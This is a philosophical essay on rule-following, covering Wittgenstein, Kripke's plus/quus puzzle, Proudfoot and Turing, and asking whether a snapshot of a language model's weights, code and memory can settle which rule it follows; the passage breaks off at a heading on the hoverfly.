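# Why a snapshot of an AI system may not settle whether it follows rules

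## Following a rule, conforming to one, and taking a snapshot

Rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of language and mind, concerns what it takes for a person, an animal or a machine to follow a rule, and what settles which rule that is. The question comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known modern form in his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Arguments about rules quickly become arguments about meaning and thought, because someone who uses the word "blue" with its usual meaning can apply it correctly or incorrectly, much as someone continuing a series of numbers can get the next number right or wrong. These arguments also bear on computers, since people say that machines add, obey instructions and keep to policies.

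Suppose a parrot or a machine produces the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and after 1000 produces 1002. A person using the rule "add 2" writes the same series. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, concludes that only the person follows the rule, even though the answers are identical. The person puts 1002 because the rule requires it, and would regard 1004 as wrong. The parrot has no sense that one continuation is right and another wrong, or that there are such things as rules.

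Most people would grant that following a rule differs from merely conforming to one, but it is harder to say where the difference lies. It might lie in what is going on inside the person at the time. Philosophers in a tradition that runs from Wittgenstein to Diane Proudfoot look elsewhere. Proudfoot's *Robots and Rule-following* reads Wittgenstein as holding that behaviour is not enough for machine intelligence, and that the machine's history and environment count as well. Applied to rules, this view leads to the claim examined here, that no description of a system at a single moment (a snapshot), however complete, settles whether the system follows a rule. A snapshot of a language model would include its numerical settings, code and stored memory, but not its past or its surroundings.

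### Conforming and following

A system conforms to a rule when it acts as the rule requires, whether for some reason or by accident. It follows a rule when it acts as the rule requires in a way that makes the rule the standard for whether its acts are correct or mistaken. Conforming is easy. For example, a toddler who pushes a pawn forward one square has conformed to the rules of chess.

Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, points out that many norms apply to people whether they like it or not. For example, anyone who thinks that it is snowing has a thought that is true or false. Someone who follows a rule is also judged against a commitment they have accepted, which may be a poor one. A gambler who bets on black after every long run of red reasons badly about roulette, but the bet is correct by the gambler's own rule, and betting on red after such a run would be a mistake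 by that rule.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines following a rule as conforming to it, or trying to, on purpose. Boghossian once agreed but changed his mind, for a reason that matters when the follower might be a machine. Suppose someone adopts the rule "answer every email on receipt" by forming an explicit intention. To act on that intention, they have to notice that an email has just arrived and infer that it needs an answer now. That inference follows *modus ponens*, the rule of logic that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". If following *modus ponens* also took an explicit intention, applying that intention would take a further inference, and so on without end. So people must follow some rules without any intention to conform to them.

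Someone can also follow a rule without being able to state it. Child describes coming across the phrase "cometh the caring people of Chicago" and hearing at once that it was wrong. He worked out why only later: "cometh" is singular. A chess player who can't recite the rules may likewise object that a bishop cannot move like that. For Child, following the rules means treating them *as* rules, as this player does. He accepts that this does not define rule-following in simpler terms, and thinks no such definition is available. His account still suggests that a system may follow a rule it cannot state, and that printing a rule on request is not enough to show that a system follows it.

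The definition of following also requires a difference between making a mistake and following some other rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 and regularly goes wrong in this way. Smith adds the nines to get 18, writes the 8, forgets to carry the 1, and adds the two remaining ones to get 2. The answer 28 is a mistake if Smith is following the rule for addition, but it is correct under the rule "add each column and never carry". Smith's answers fit that second rule better than they fit addition.

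Any run of answers fits some rule perfectly, so if the best-fitting rule were always the one a person follows, nobody could ever make a mistake. To say that Smith is adding badly rather than doing something else well, we need a fact that makes addition the standard despite Smith's answers. The theories in later sections are largely rival proposals about what that fact could be.

### Plus and quus

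Kripke's puzzle raises the same difficulty for someone who has never made an error. Imagine a person who has added many numbers, every one of them below 57. (The figure is arbitrary. Everyone's past sums have some upper limit.) This person now meets 68 + 57 for the first time, works it out and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5. In the past, the sceptic suggests, the person used the word "plus" and the sign "+" for a different function, *quus*, which runs as follows:

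- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Since 68 and 57 are not both below 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. Someone who meant quus all along, and wants to go on using the sign in the same way, should answer 5. Kripke calls it absurd to suggest that the person meant quus, but he argues that if the suggestion is false, some fact about the person must make it false. The record of past sums contains no such fact, because plus and quus give the same result for every pair of numbers in it.

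Adding more sums to the record does not help. Replacing the cut-off of 57 with any number N gives a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below N and otherwise yields 5. A finite record has a largest number in it, and every function whose N is above that number fits the whole record. Each new sum rules out finitely many of these functions and leaves infinitely many. For example, when the person answers 125 to 68 + 57, this rules out the functions with N at 68 or less, but those with N at 69 or more remain.

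Kripke's sceptic extends the doubt to general procedures for addition, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. An objector may say that people learn such a procedure rather than a bare list of examples, but the sceptic asks what they meant by "count", since their past uses of that word are also finite and fit deviant functions. The argument also applies to words that have nothing to do with numbers. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells Kripke's version for the word "table", in which a speaker may always have meant *tabair*, which covers any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair found there. If the speaker has never used "table" at the Eiffel Tower, their past uses fit both meanings.

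Most readers take this puzzle to be about what makes it true that a person means addition by "+", rather than about how anyone could know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains why. The sceptic grants that 68 plus 57 is 125, and that the person remembers every past sum, calculates without error and has full access to their own mind. The sceptic then asks what, if anything, made it true that this person meant addition by "+". If nothing did, even a person with a perfect memory has no such fact to recall. Philosophers call a claim about what makes something true *constitutive*, in contrast to a claim about what is evidence for it. Not everyone accepts this division of the puzzle. Hannah Ginsborg, in a chapter that Verheggen summarises, traces the puzzle to whether a person can know that the present answer is the correct way to go on.

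Kripke's sceptic considers several candidates for the missing fact, including mental images, dispositions and the workings of a machine, and rejects them all. Kripke then offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a response that accepts this result and relies on agreement within a community. Many philosophers reject at least one of these steps, and Verheggen judges the issues to be as unresolved now as when Kripke raised them. The argument's claim that a finite list of correct answers fits more than one rule is not in serious dispute.

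### Three readings of the claim

"A snapshot cannot settle which rule a system follows" can mean at least three different things, and they call for different evidence.

The problem may be practical, in that the snapshot contains the answer but nobody can read it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, observes that anyone can look at the billions of numbers that make up a model but hardly anyone knows what they mean, so people judge the system by its behaviour instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, also describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. On this reading, better tools for interpreting the snapshot would solve the problem.

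The claim may instead be about tests. However many questions a system answers correctly, its answers fit several rules, because the cut-off N can always be set higher. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models this way in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. In their version, the finite training data replace the person's past sums, and success on any further finite set of examples does not by itself show that the model has acquired the general rule.

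This point about tests is sound, but it does not apply to a snapshot, which fixes what the system would do even on questions no one has asked, whereas a test record lists only what it did. Anyone who suspects that a model computes quus with a cut-off at 57 can run a copy on 68 + 57 and check the answer. Someone who could survey the whole snapshot would know the model's response to every sum it can accept as input.

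Even then, two gaps would remain. The first is that a model accepts only so much text at once, so some numbers are too long for it to respond to, and a rival function can differ from addition on those numbers. Kripke made the corresponding point about people, whose lives and brains are finite. The second gap, which Smith identified, is that a complete list of what a system would answer does not show which answers, if any, are mistakes.

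Those gaps allow for the constitutive reading, on which the snapshot doesn't contain the fact in question. A physicist could describe every fibre of a banknote and a perfect forgery and find no difference. Only the banknote is money, because of where it came from and the institutions around it. On the constitutive reading, following a rule is like being a genuine banknote, so two systems with identical snapshots could follow different rules, or one could follow a rule that the other merely conforms to. Neither the practical reading nor the point about tests implies this. The banknote example shows only that a snapshot can leave out some facts about a thing, and it would take a separate argument to show that rule-following is one of them.

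The constitutive reading is also easy to confuse with the much weaker claim that a model's past is good evidence of what it will do. If an engineer learns that a model's training included thousands of long sums with correct answers, she has a reason to expect it to get the next long sum right. Everyone can accept this, including people who think the model's present make-up alone determines which rule it follows. Later sections test each of the three readings, the constitutive one at greatest length.

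### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple connected units that takes in text and produces text. Each connection has a strength, called a *weight*, and a large model has billions of them. Programmers write the code that runs the network, but the weights result from training, and nobody enters a rule for addition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a series of stages.

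Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. In *pretraining*, the model processes this material piece by piece. A language model is typically trained to predict what comes next. Given "68 + 57 =", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. If the actual text continues with "125", the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make "125" more probable in that context. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of behaving towards a user.

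*Post-training* supplies that. Developers train the base model further on examples of good replies, on ratings of its replies by people or other models, or on rewards that a program gives automatically, for instance for a correct sum. Since early 2025, according to the report, capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model generate intermediate steps before it answers.

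Training corrects a model in more than one way. Pretraining moves the weights towards whatever the text contains, including its errors, while some kinds of post-training move them towards what a person or program has judged to be right. This difference matters to theories that say a history of correction determines which rule a system follows.

Once training ends, developers usually keep the weights fixed while the model is in use, so a conversation does not alter them. The text given to the model does change. It consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages (the *prompt*) and the model's own replies so far. The network uses this text to compute probabilities for the next piece of text, and the program normally picks one partly at random, so the same question can receive different answers. Suppose a model answered 125 to 68 + 57 in ninety-eight runs out of a hundred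 and 115 in the other two. The probabilities alone would not make the two answers of 115 slips, though we would naturally call them that, just as Smith's habits do not make 28 a slip.

The phrase "the model" can also refer to several things. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which discusses what counts as a single individual among language models, sets out a classification by the philosopher David Chalmers. It distinguishes the trained model, a particular piece of hardware running it, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the *thread*, which is the conversation as a continuing whole. In practice, these don't always correspond one to one. One chip can process many conversations at once, and different machines can handle successive parts of the same conversation. Some services also switch models partway through a conversation, sending easy questions to a standard model and hard ones to a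 model built for longer reasoning.

Many systems also have memory and tools. A tool is another program that the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator, and a model that passes 68 + 57 to a calculator doesn't have to do the sum in its own network. Memory usually consists of files that the system reads when it starts. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether AI agents keep a stable identity over time. The test program writes an identity into a private directory once and then holds 32 separate conversations with the agent. No dialogue carries over between conversations, so whatever persists comes from the file the agent reloads at each start, not from its weights.

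### What a snapshot includes and leaves out

A snapshot here includes the weights, the code that runs them and chooses the output, the standing instructions and the memory files. For a conversation in progress, it also includes the text so far. If a service switches between models, the snapshot includes all of them and the program that switches between them. If it included only the weights, it would be too easy to show that a snapshot cannot settle which rule a system follows. For example, an agent might keep a note in its memory file to round every total to the nearest ten. An inspector who saw the weights but not the note would misjudge the rule, but only because the snapshot left out part of the present system.

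It is less clear which tools belong in the snapshot. A calculator program installed alongside the model clearly does. A search engine that another company runs and changes daily looks more like part of the surroundings. The philosophical dispute doesn't require drawing the line in one exact place, as long as it stays the same throughout an argument.

A snapshot leaves out the system's past and the world around it. The past includes the training text, the ratings and rewards, the discarded earlier versions, and the developers' reasons for keeping one version and dropping another. The surroundings include the users who rely on the answers and complain about wrong ones, the engineers who repair faults, and the wider community of people who already use "+" to add. A model may have records of some of this. For example, it may have processed articles about its own training, and a memory file may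 hold a user's complaint. The snapshot then includes those records but not the events they describe.

Training affects the weights, and an investigator can sometimes infer from them how the system was trained. But two different courses of training could in principle produce the same weights, and an investigator who had only the weights could not tell which had taken place.

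## Wittgenstein on training and custom, and Proudfoot on robots

If two courses of training can end in the same weights, anyone who thinks it matters which one took place needs an argument. Diane Proudfoot's argument draws on imagined cases in Wittgenstein, most of them about reading, calculating and playing games. In a typical case, two people or machines do the same thing at a given moment, but their pasts, futures or surroundings differ, and Wittgenstein asks whether the same verb applies to both. The cases come from *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, and *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a selection from his manuscripts. Wittgenstein distrusted philosophical theories and did not offer the cases as support for one, so it is far from obvious how much they prove.

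### The pupil and the reading machine

Wittgenstein uses "reading" to mean turning print into speech, whether or not the reader understands it. He compares a practised reader with a beginner who spells out some words, guesses others and knows parts of the passage by heart. When both say the same printed word aloud, Wittgenstein says, the same things may pass through their minds. But they differ in what they have learned and in how they would do on the rest of the page. The teacher says that the beginner was not really reading, and most people would agree.

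Even if nothing differs in their minds, Wittgenstein does not rule out a difference in their brains. He calls such mechanisms hypotheses, which people devise to explain what they observe, and he suspects that people are convinced there *must* be one more because the picture appeals to them than because of anything they have found. A few pages earlier, he says that anyone who describes knowing the alphabet as a state of some mental apparatus, perhaps the brain, needs a way of finding out the structure of the apparatus "as distinct from its effects" (in the fourth edition's translation of *Philosophical Investigations*). Nobody could do this for a reader's brain when Wittgenstein was writing. An engineer can at least list the parts of a language model, so this objection has less force against claims about weights.

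Next he imagines a trainer teaching people to serve as living reading machines. An untrained pupil happens to make roughly the right sound for a written word. A bystander says that the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting words right, and eventually the teacher announces that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the pupil read that first word unless someone lays down a definition, such as the first word in the first run of fifty correct ones. Only what follows the original sound changes during the story, and the teacher ends up with no verdict on the first word by itself.

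In the same remark Wittgenstein mentions a mechanical device that turns marks into sounds, much as a pianola turns the holes in a paper roll into notes. He allows that one could say this device read only after someone had connected certain parts with wires. This makes it harder to apply his remarks about pupils directly to computers. A teacher who says that the pupil can now read means that his behaviour has changed, but an engineer who says it of the device may mean its wiring, which is part of its present make-up. A language model is like the pupil because it learned from examples, but it is also like the device because an engineer can examine its internal workings.

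Wittgenstein also considers the idea that reading is a special experience. A man who pretends to read a Russian sentence while reciting it from memory will feel like a cheat. But if a drug gave a fluent reader the same feeling while he read out a text he had never seen, few people would conclude that he was not reading it. Wittgenstein then considers whether reading means deriving the sounds from the marks. His example is a pupil who copies print into handwriting using a two-column table. If the pupil always writes *b* for A and *c* for B, he is still using the table, in an odd way. If he shifts the scheme by one letter each time, it becomes hard to say where this procedure ends and random writing begins. Wittgenstein concludes that "read" covers a family of cases, and that people apply different criteria to it in different circumstances. This fits badly with any theory that reading always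 consists in one thing, such as a history of training.

The best-known pupil in the book learns to write number series on command and passes every test up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue "+2" from there, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. (Kripke's quus example derives from this one.) His training and past answers match those of any other child, and he differs only in how he continues. Everyone says that he should have written 1002, and Wittgenstein asks what makes that so. Answering that the teacher meant him to write 1002 doesn't help unless we can say what his meaning it consisted of. Wittgenstein suggests that the criterion for how people mean a formula is, for example, how they always use it and how they learned to use it. He invents a sign, "x!2", which might mean x² or 2x. Someone who had applied it only to the number 2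 would have written 4 on either meaning. Applied to 3, it gives 9 on the first meaning and 6 on the second.

This is about as close as Wittgenstein comes to the view that training determines which rule a learner follows, yet the boy had the training. If training alone determines the rule, he is following "add 2" and getting it wrong. But Wittgenstein suggests that the boy naturally understands "+2" as an instruction to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000, and so on. What teaching achieves depends on how the learner reacts to it, as Wittgenstein had already remarked about the first lessons in counting.

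### The machine as a picture of its own movement

People often feel that everything a machine will do is already inside it. Wittgenstein traces this feeling to the habit of using machines, and drawings of machines, as symbols. An engineering student who is given a drawing of two meshed cogwheels will work out that when the left one turns clockwise, the right one turns anticlockwise. She ignores worn teeth and melting metal, though she would consider them if she had to predict what a real pair of wheels would do on a hot day. The wheels have the same shape in both cases, and only her use of it changes. The movement follows from the drawing with complete certainty because she has learned to derive it from drawings of that kind, whereas the real wheels will move that way only if nothing breaks.

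Wittgenstein thinks it is a mistake to credit the actual machine with the certainty that belongs to the machine as a symbol, as though its correct movements lay inside it like objects in a drawer. A snapshot of a language model describes the actual machine. To tell whether an output shows the machine working properly or going wrong, someone has to compare it with the machine that people meant to build or thought they were using. Wittgenstein's remarks give a reason to doubt that the parts alone supply this comparison, but no reason to think that training in particular does.

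### Signposts and games of chess

Wittgenstein asks what connects a signpost with a walker's turning the way it points. His first answer is that the walker has been trained to react to the sign in this way and now does so. He then objects that this explains only how people came to go by the signpost, not what going by it consists in. He replies that a person goes by a signpost only in so far as there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. A walker might make the same turn at the same post in a country where nobody has ever used a pointing board to show the way. The reader is meant to agree that she would not be going by a signpost, even if some private habit made her turn.

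So in the passage people quote most often to support the importance of training, training is not enough without custom. Wittgenstein goes on to say that there cannot have been just one occasion in history on which someone obeyed a rule, just as there cannot have been only one on which someone made a report or gave an order. He calls these things, along with playing chess, "customs (uses, institutions)".

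Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games sitting at a chessboard and going through the moves of a game, with everything passing through their minds that passes through the minds of players. Observers from a chess-playing country would say that they were playing chess. He then imagines the two yelling and stamping instead, in such a way that some set of rules translates each yell and stamp into a chess move. The pattern is the same under translation, but nobody associates these outward actions with a game. Wittgenstein asks what right an observer would have to call this a game, and plainly expects the answer "none". The example counts against an idea that comes easily to people who work with computers, that a process is an instance of chess or arithmetic if its steps map on to the steps of chess or arithmetic. It is less clear whether Wittgenstein thinks the two at the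 board are playing chess, because he reports what observers would say without adding that they would be right.

An imaginary opponent in the book objects that intention needs no custom, because two people could intend to play chess in a world without any other games, and could even begin a game before someone interrupted them. Wittgenstein replies that the rules make chess the game it is, and asks how all those rules are present in the mind of someone who merely intends to play. He finds the connection between "let's play chess" and the rules in the list of rules, the training that teaches people the game, and the daily practice of playing it.

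### An accidental calculator and two minutes of England

In Part V of *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that has come into existence by accident. Someone accidentally presses its keys, or an animal walks over them, and the machine produces the product of 25 and 20. Does it calculate? It has the same mechanism and gives the same answer as a manufactured machine, but it differs in two ways, since nobody designed it and nobody is using it. Wittgenstein's comments concern its use. He says that mathematical signs must also be used "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning in ordinary life, and that without this a game with signs is not mathematics. Similarly, moving chairs from one arrangement to another is not a logical inference if the arrangements have no linguistic function.

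We can test which difference matters by giving the machine a use without changing its origin. Suppose a farmer finds it, learns what the keys do and works out her bills on it for thirty years. Few people would want to say that her machine doesn't calculate while the identical one in the shop does. If that is right, the machine's accidental origin wasn't what made it attractive to say that it didn't calculate.

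The example in Part VI, section 34, also controls for surroundings. In the middle of a wilderness, a god creates a country that lasts for two minutes and exactly copies part of England, with everything that goes on there in that time. Children sit in school, and one man does exactly what a mathematician in England is doing as he calculates. The copy includes the schoolroom and the neighbours, and lacks only the time before and after. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say that this man is calculating. He suggests that we could imagine a past and a continuation of these two minutes that would make us call the same activity something quite different. He leaves the details open, but the people might, for example, copy out figures in mourning for the dead and burn the sheets at sunset without ever checking a result.

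This is the Wittgenstein example that bears most directly on snapshots, because it extends the snapshot from one man to a whole society, and the snapshot still lacks a continuation as well as a past.

### Proudfoot's conclusion about robots

Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written widely on Turing and Wittgenstein, published two papers in 2004 that apply these ideas to machines: *Robots and Rule-following* and *The Implications of an Externalist Theory of Rule-Following Behaviour for Robot Cognition*. An *externalist* theory of an ability holds that whether something has the ability depends partly on matters outside it. Proudfoot credits Wittgenstein with being the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. In *Robots and Rule-following* she concludes that most, even all, future computers and robots that go by the name of artificially intelligent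 will not use language, possess concepts or reason. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Whether something has psychological capacities, such as following a rule, depends on its history and environment as well as its behaviour.
2. Using language, possessing concepts and reasoning all involve following rules.
3. Only an appropriate history and environment will do, and a machine may lack them however well it performs.
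4. Most future computers and robots, and perhaps all of them, will lack them.
5. So most of these machines, and perhaps all of them, will not use language, possess concepts or reason.

Proudfoot states the externalism and the conclusion, but the steps between them are a reconstruction of what the argument needs. Unlike the other steps, the claim about what future machines will lack is a forecast, and it could turn out false even if Wittgenstein was right about everything else. Because her conclusion depends on this forecast, it concerns what machines *will* do and leaves open what they could do. It would not apply to a robot with a suitable upbringing among people.

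The link between rules and concepts has some independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to smoke one particular brand of cigar. Only that brand satisfies the desire, so the desire sorts outcomes into those that accord with it and those that don't, as a rule sorts actions. An argument that there are no facts about which rule someone follows may then also show that there are no facts about what they think or want. But Proudfoot needs more than this similarity between desires and rules. Boghossian uses the example of the thought that it is snowing, which is true or false whatever the thinker has committed themselves to. This suggests that a creature might have thoughts with standards of correctness without *following* a rule in having them. Someone could accept everything Wittgenstein says about signposts and still reject the second step.

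Proudfoot objects only to AI's "traditional and romantic goal" of making an artificial thinking thing, not to AI as such. She thinks the argument supports researchers who want to build high-performance information-processing systems and don't claim that these systems think or understand. A machine that outperforms every human accountant is therefore not a counterexample. Test scores also can't confirm or refute the argument's first step, which is a claim about what they leave out.

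In *Child machines*, Proudfoot asks what makes a certain shape of the face a smile. She considers Kismet, a robot head with movable features that Cynthia Breazeal designed to draw out the responses people give to babies. Proudfoot argues that a real smile belongs to a fluid sequence of expressions. People smile when greeting friends and not when greeting enemies, and what they do next makes the smile welcoming rather than cynical. Kismet has none of this further behaviour, so it does not smile, even if people smile back at it.

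The features that Proudfoot finds missing in Kismet are all things it might do or contexts it might do them in, not facts about its past. She does mention history when she describes how infants learn. A baby makes the shape without meaning anything by it, an adult takes it as a sign of how the baby feels and smiles back, and over time the baby learns to smile. But if an engineer gave a robot the full range of behaviour in an afternoon, her test for a smile would not exclude it, and only the separate claim about history would. Proudfoot sees no reason to believe that a machine could never smile, and thinks only that it is premature to claim to have built one that does.

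### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing also thought that a machine had to be educated, and in 1950 he proposed that researchers simulate a child's mind and teach it instead of writing a program to simulate an adult's. He had already tried something similar on a small scale with his "P-type" machine, which, as Proudfoot describes it, began with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. The teacher was to give pain when the machine's behaviour was wrong and pleasure when it was particularly right. Turing saw that this would not be enough, since a child who had to find out the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. He therefore added "unemotional" inputs through which the teacher could communicate.

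He found the results disappointing. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and he thought the method too unlike the way people teach children for the experiment to count as a real success. He also had no suitable electronic computer, so this first attempt to teach a machine by reward and punishment ran on a "paper machine", meaning a person following rules with pencil, paper and rubber.

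Despite this interest in education, Turing gave it no part in deciding whether a machine is intelligent. In *Robots and Rule-following* Proudfoot contrasts him with Wittgenstein on this point, writing that Turing was concerned only with behaviour. Proudfoot (2020) later gave a more complicated account in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, rejecting the reading of Turing as a behaviourist. In his imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a human being, and the score depends on how the interrogator responds. In 1948 Turing had written that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. On Proudfoot's reading, his criterion is that a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game.

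The training that matters in Turing's remark is the observer's. On either reading, the machine's own past is not part of the criterion. Turing valued education as the practical way to produce a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. If two machines were in exactly the same state, but one had had years of schooling and the other had come together by a fluke, they would do equally well in the imitation game, and Turing would have no ground for calling one intelligent and not the other. On Proudfoot's reading, Wittgenstein would find such a ground in their different histories.

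The P-type also raises a difficulty for Proudfoot, because it had a crude history of correction. When Wittgenstein describes teaching someone to continue a pattern, the teacher uses "expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation, encouragement". The P-type's pleasure and pain signals cover agreement and rejection, and arguably nothing else. If the appropriate history requires all four, the P-type lacked it, but if correction is enough, the P-type had some, even though it learned poorly. Proudfoot's argument needs an account of which histories are appropriate, and Wittgenstein's examples do not provide one.

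### Whether the past is necessary

Even if everyone agrees about what to call the activity in each of these examples, it does not follow that a past is part of what makes it that activity. People might be using the past only to decide which word to apply.

Some of Wittgenstein's remarks do read this way. In one example, B watches A write down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, thinks of the formula n² + n − 1, and exclaims that he can go on. The formula might occur to someone who did not understand it, so Wittgenstein says that the circumstances justify B's exclamation, for instance that B had learned algebra and had used such formulas before. These circumstances are plainly part of B's history, but Wittgenstein adds that the exclamation is not shorthand for a description of them. He also says that B may be right to say he can go on even if no formula occurred to him.

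The remarks on custom are stronger. Wittgenstein says that a person goes by a signpost only in so far as there is a regular use of signposts, which makes that use a condition of the activity and not just a clue to it. But he also calls his remark that nobody could obey a rule just once "a note on the grammar" of the expression, meaning a note on how people use the words. Whether such a note settles anything about machines depends on the kind of word in question. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because of facts outside the paper. Whether a lump of metal is gold depends instead on its atomic structure, so pyrite was never gold, even when people who judged by colour and feel called it that. The Wittgensteinian argument needs "follows a rule" to be like "money". A critic who thinks it is more like "gold", with some inner mechanism in place of the atomic structure, can accept every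 observation about what people say and deny that anything follows about what a machine is doing.

If the word is like "money", the examples show that something outside the moment is necessary, but they leave open whether it has to be a past, because none of them changes only the past. The accidental calculator lacks a user as well as a maker. The untrained pupil's first word changes its standing, if at all, because of what he does later. Wittgenstein also remarks that one might teach a dog to howl on certain occasions as if it were in pain, but that even with this training it would not be pretending, because the surroundings that pretence needs would be missing.

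The two-minute England comes closest to a clean test, and it becomes a sharper one if the god lets the country last fifty years. The mathematician finishes his calculation, corrects a slip in the third line, and goes on to teach children who grow up to build bridges that stand. It would be perverse to insist after fifty years that, because the country began without a past, nobody there had ever calculated. A defender of history can fairly reply that by then these people have a past and that they acquired the ability gradually, which suits Wittgenstein's view that there need be no first word that the pupil read. But a defender who says this can no longer claim that the ability has to come from the right kind of beginning. Calculating still takes time, though, and two minutes with nothing before or after them may be too little to count.

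Proudfoot's first step requires an appropriate *history*, but the examples seem to support a weaker claim. They make it plausible that an activity counts as following a rule only as part of a longer stretch of conduct in suitable surroundings. They do little to show that this stretch must lie in the past or include training by someone else.

### One person or many

Philosophers have disagreed about whether a custom, in Wittgenstein's sense, requires a group. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had been Wittgenstein's student and friend, argued in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* (1989) that there can be rules only where the members of a community agree in how they apply them. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, Oxford philosophers who wrote a large commentary on the *Investigations*, replied the next year in *Malcolm on Language and Rules* that a practice needs regular repetition over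 time, which one person could supply.

Wittgenstein asks whether obeying a rule is something that "only one man" could do, and do "only once in his life". He answers that there cannot have been only one *occasion*, but at that point he says nothing about only one man. A little later he concludes that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because otherwise thinking one was obeying it would be the same as obeying it. Baker and Hacker can take this to exclude a rule that no one else could even in principle understand. A castaway who cuts a notch for each day, and goes back to add one he missed, can be wrong about his tally, and anyone who landed on the island could see how it worked.

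Other remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* fit this reading. Wittgenstein imagines human beings who speak only in monologue, giving themselves orders and blaming themselves when they disobey, and he thinks an explorer might manage to translate what they say. He also imagines a drugged man who "reads" five invented marks as the letters of ABOVE. When someone shows him the marks in reverse, he reads EVOBA, and he keeps to the same values in further tests. Because he is consistent, Wittgenstein says, we would be inclined to say that he was making up an alphabet for himself and reading by it. By contrast, Wittgenstein describes someone who traces a line with one leg of a pair of compasses while opening and closing them with great care, so that the other leg draws a second line. No observer can find any regularity in this or learn to do it, and Wittgenstein is inclined to say that the line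 the man traces is not a rule for him. The man lacks a technique that others *could* learn, and it makes no difference whether anyone else is present.

Some of Wittgenstein's texts also support Malcolm. Wittgenstein calls the common behaviour of mankind the system of reference by which people interpret an unknown language. He says that the words "agreement" and "rule" are cousins, and that a language needs agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he compares asking whether only one person could follow a rule to asking whether one person alone could trade. A defender of Malcolm can also point out that Wittgenstein doesn't say how the monologue speakers learned to talk. They may have learned from their parents and later stopped talking to one another, in which case they were once part of a community.

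Baker and Hacker's reading fits the passage about customs better, since Wittgenstein pointedly answers only the part of his question about whether someone could follow a rule only once. Support for the communal reading has to come from his remarks about agreement, or from a separate argument, such as the one Kripke builds on Wittgenstein's behalf, that a solitary person has nothing to check their own impression of being right against.

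A machine would have to meet different conditions under the two readings. If one individual's practice is enough, a system that ran for years, kept its earlier results and went back to correct them might have a custom of its own without anyone else. Much of what a snapshot left out would then be the system's own conduct, and someone could predict a good deal of it by running a copy forward. If Malcolm was right, the snapshot leaves out the other people a custom requires, and running a copy forward would not supply them.

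## How past selection and learning could fix the rule

Wittgenstein's examples suggest that following a rule depends on something outside the moment, but they don't explain which histories count or why any should. Several later philosophers have tried to explain this, and most of them begin with biology. A heart's job is to pump blood, and a stopped heart is failing at that job, though it never had a plan and no longer has any tendency to pump. A common explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so kept animals alive. If a history of selection can make pumping the standard for hearts, a history of selection or learning might make addition the standard for someone's answers. This is the *history view*, on which past selection or learning fixes which rule a system follows. Such a history could provide the kind of fact needed in Smith's case, one that makes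 28 a mistake however regularly Smith gives that answer.

### Sellars and the dance of the bees

In 1954, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars discussed a regress that arises if learning a language means learning to obey the rules for its words. Obeying a rule, in the full sense, means understanding it and acting on it, and people state rules in words. A child would therefore need to know one language before learning another, and would have had to learn the rules of that earlier language too, and so on. The regress does not arise if speakers merely conform to the rules, but Sellars thought this description left too much out, because it is no coincidence that a fluent speaker's words come in the right order.

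Sellars therefore described a category in between, *pattern-governed behaviour*, which occurs because of the pattern it belongs to, although the agent consults no rule and doesn't intend to produce the pattern. His example was the honeybee that comes back from a field of clover and performs a dance that sends other bees there. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind, but each turn and wiggle occurs because of its place in the whole. Earlier bees whose wiring produced dances of this form did better than bees without it, and today's bees inherited the wiring. In people, training can do what natural selection did for the bees. In a 1974 definition quoted in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars writes that the tendency to produce the pattern "has been selectively reinforced" and that the contrary tendency has been extinguished.

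The "because" in this definition refers to earlier events. If a bee with the same wiring formed by chance, it would make the same movements, but not because dances of that form had worked before. So two bees could match in every present detail, and only one of them would show pattern-governed behaviour. However, the definition doesn't specify *which* pattern governs the behaviour. Any stretch of reinforced behaviour fits countless patterns, just as any list of sums fits both plus and quus.

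### The hoverfly's rule

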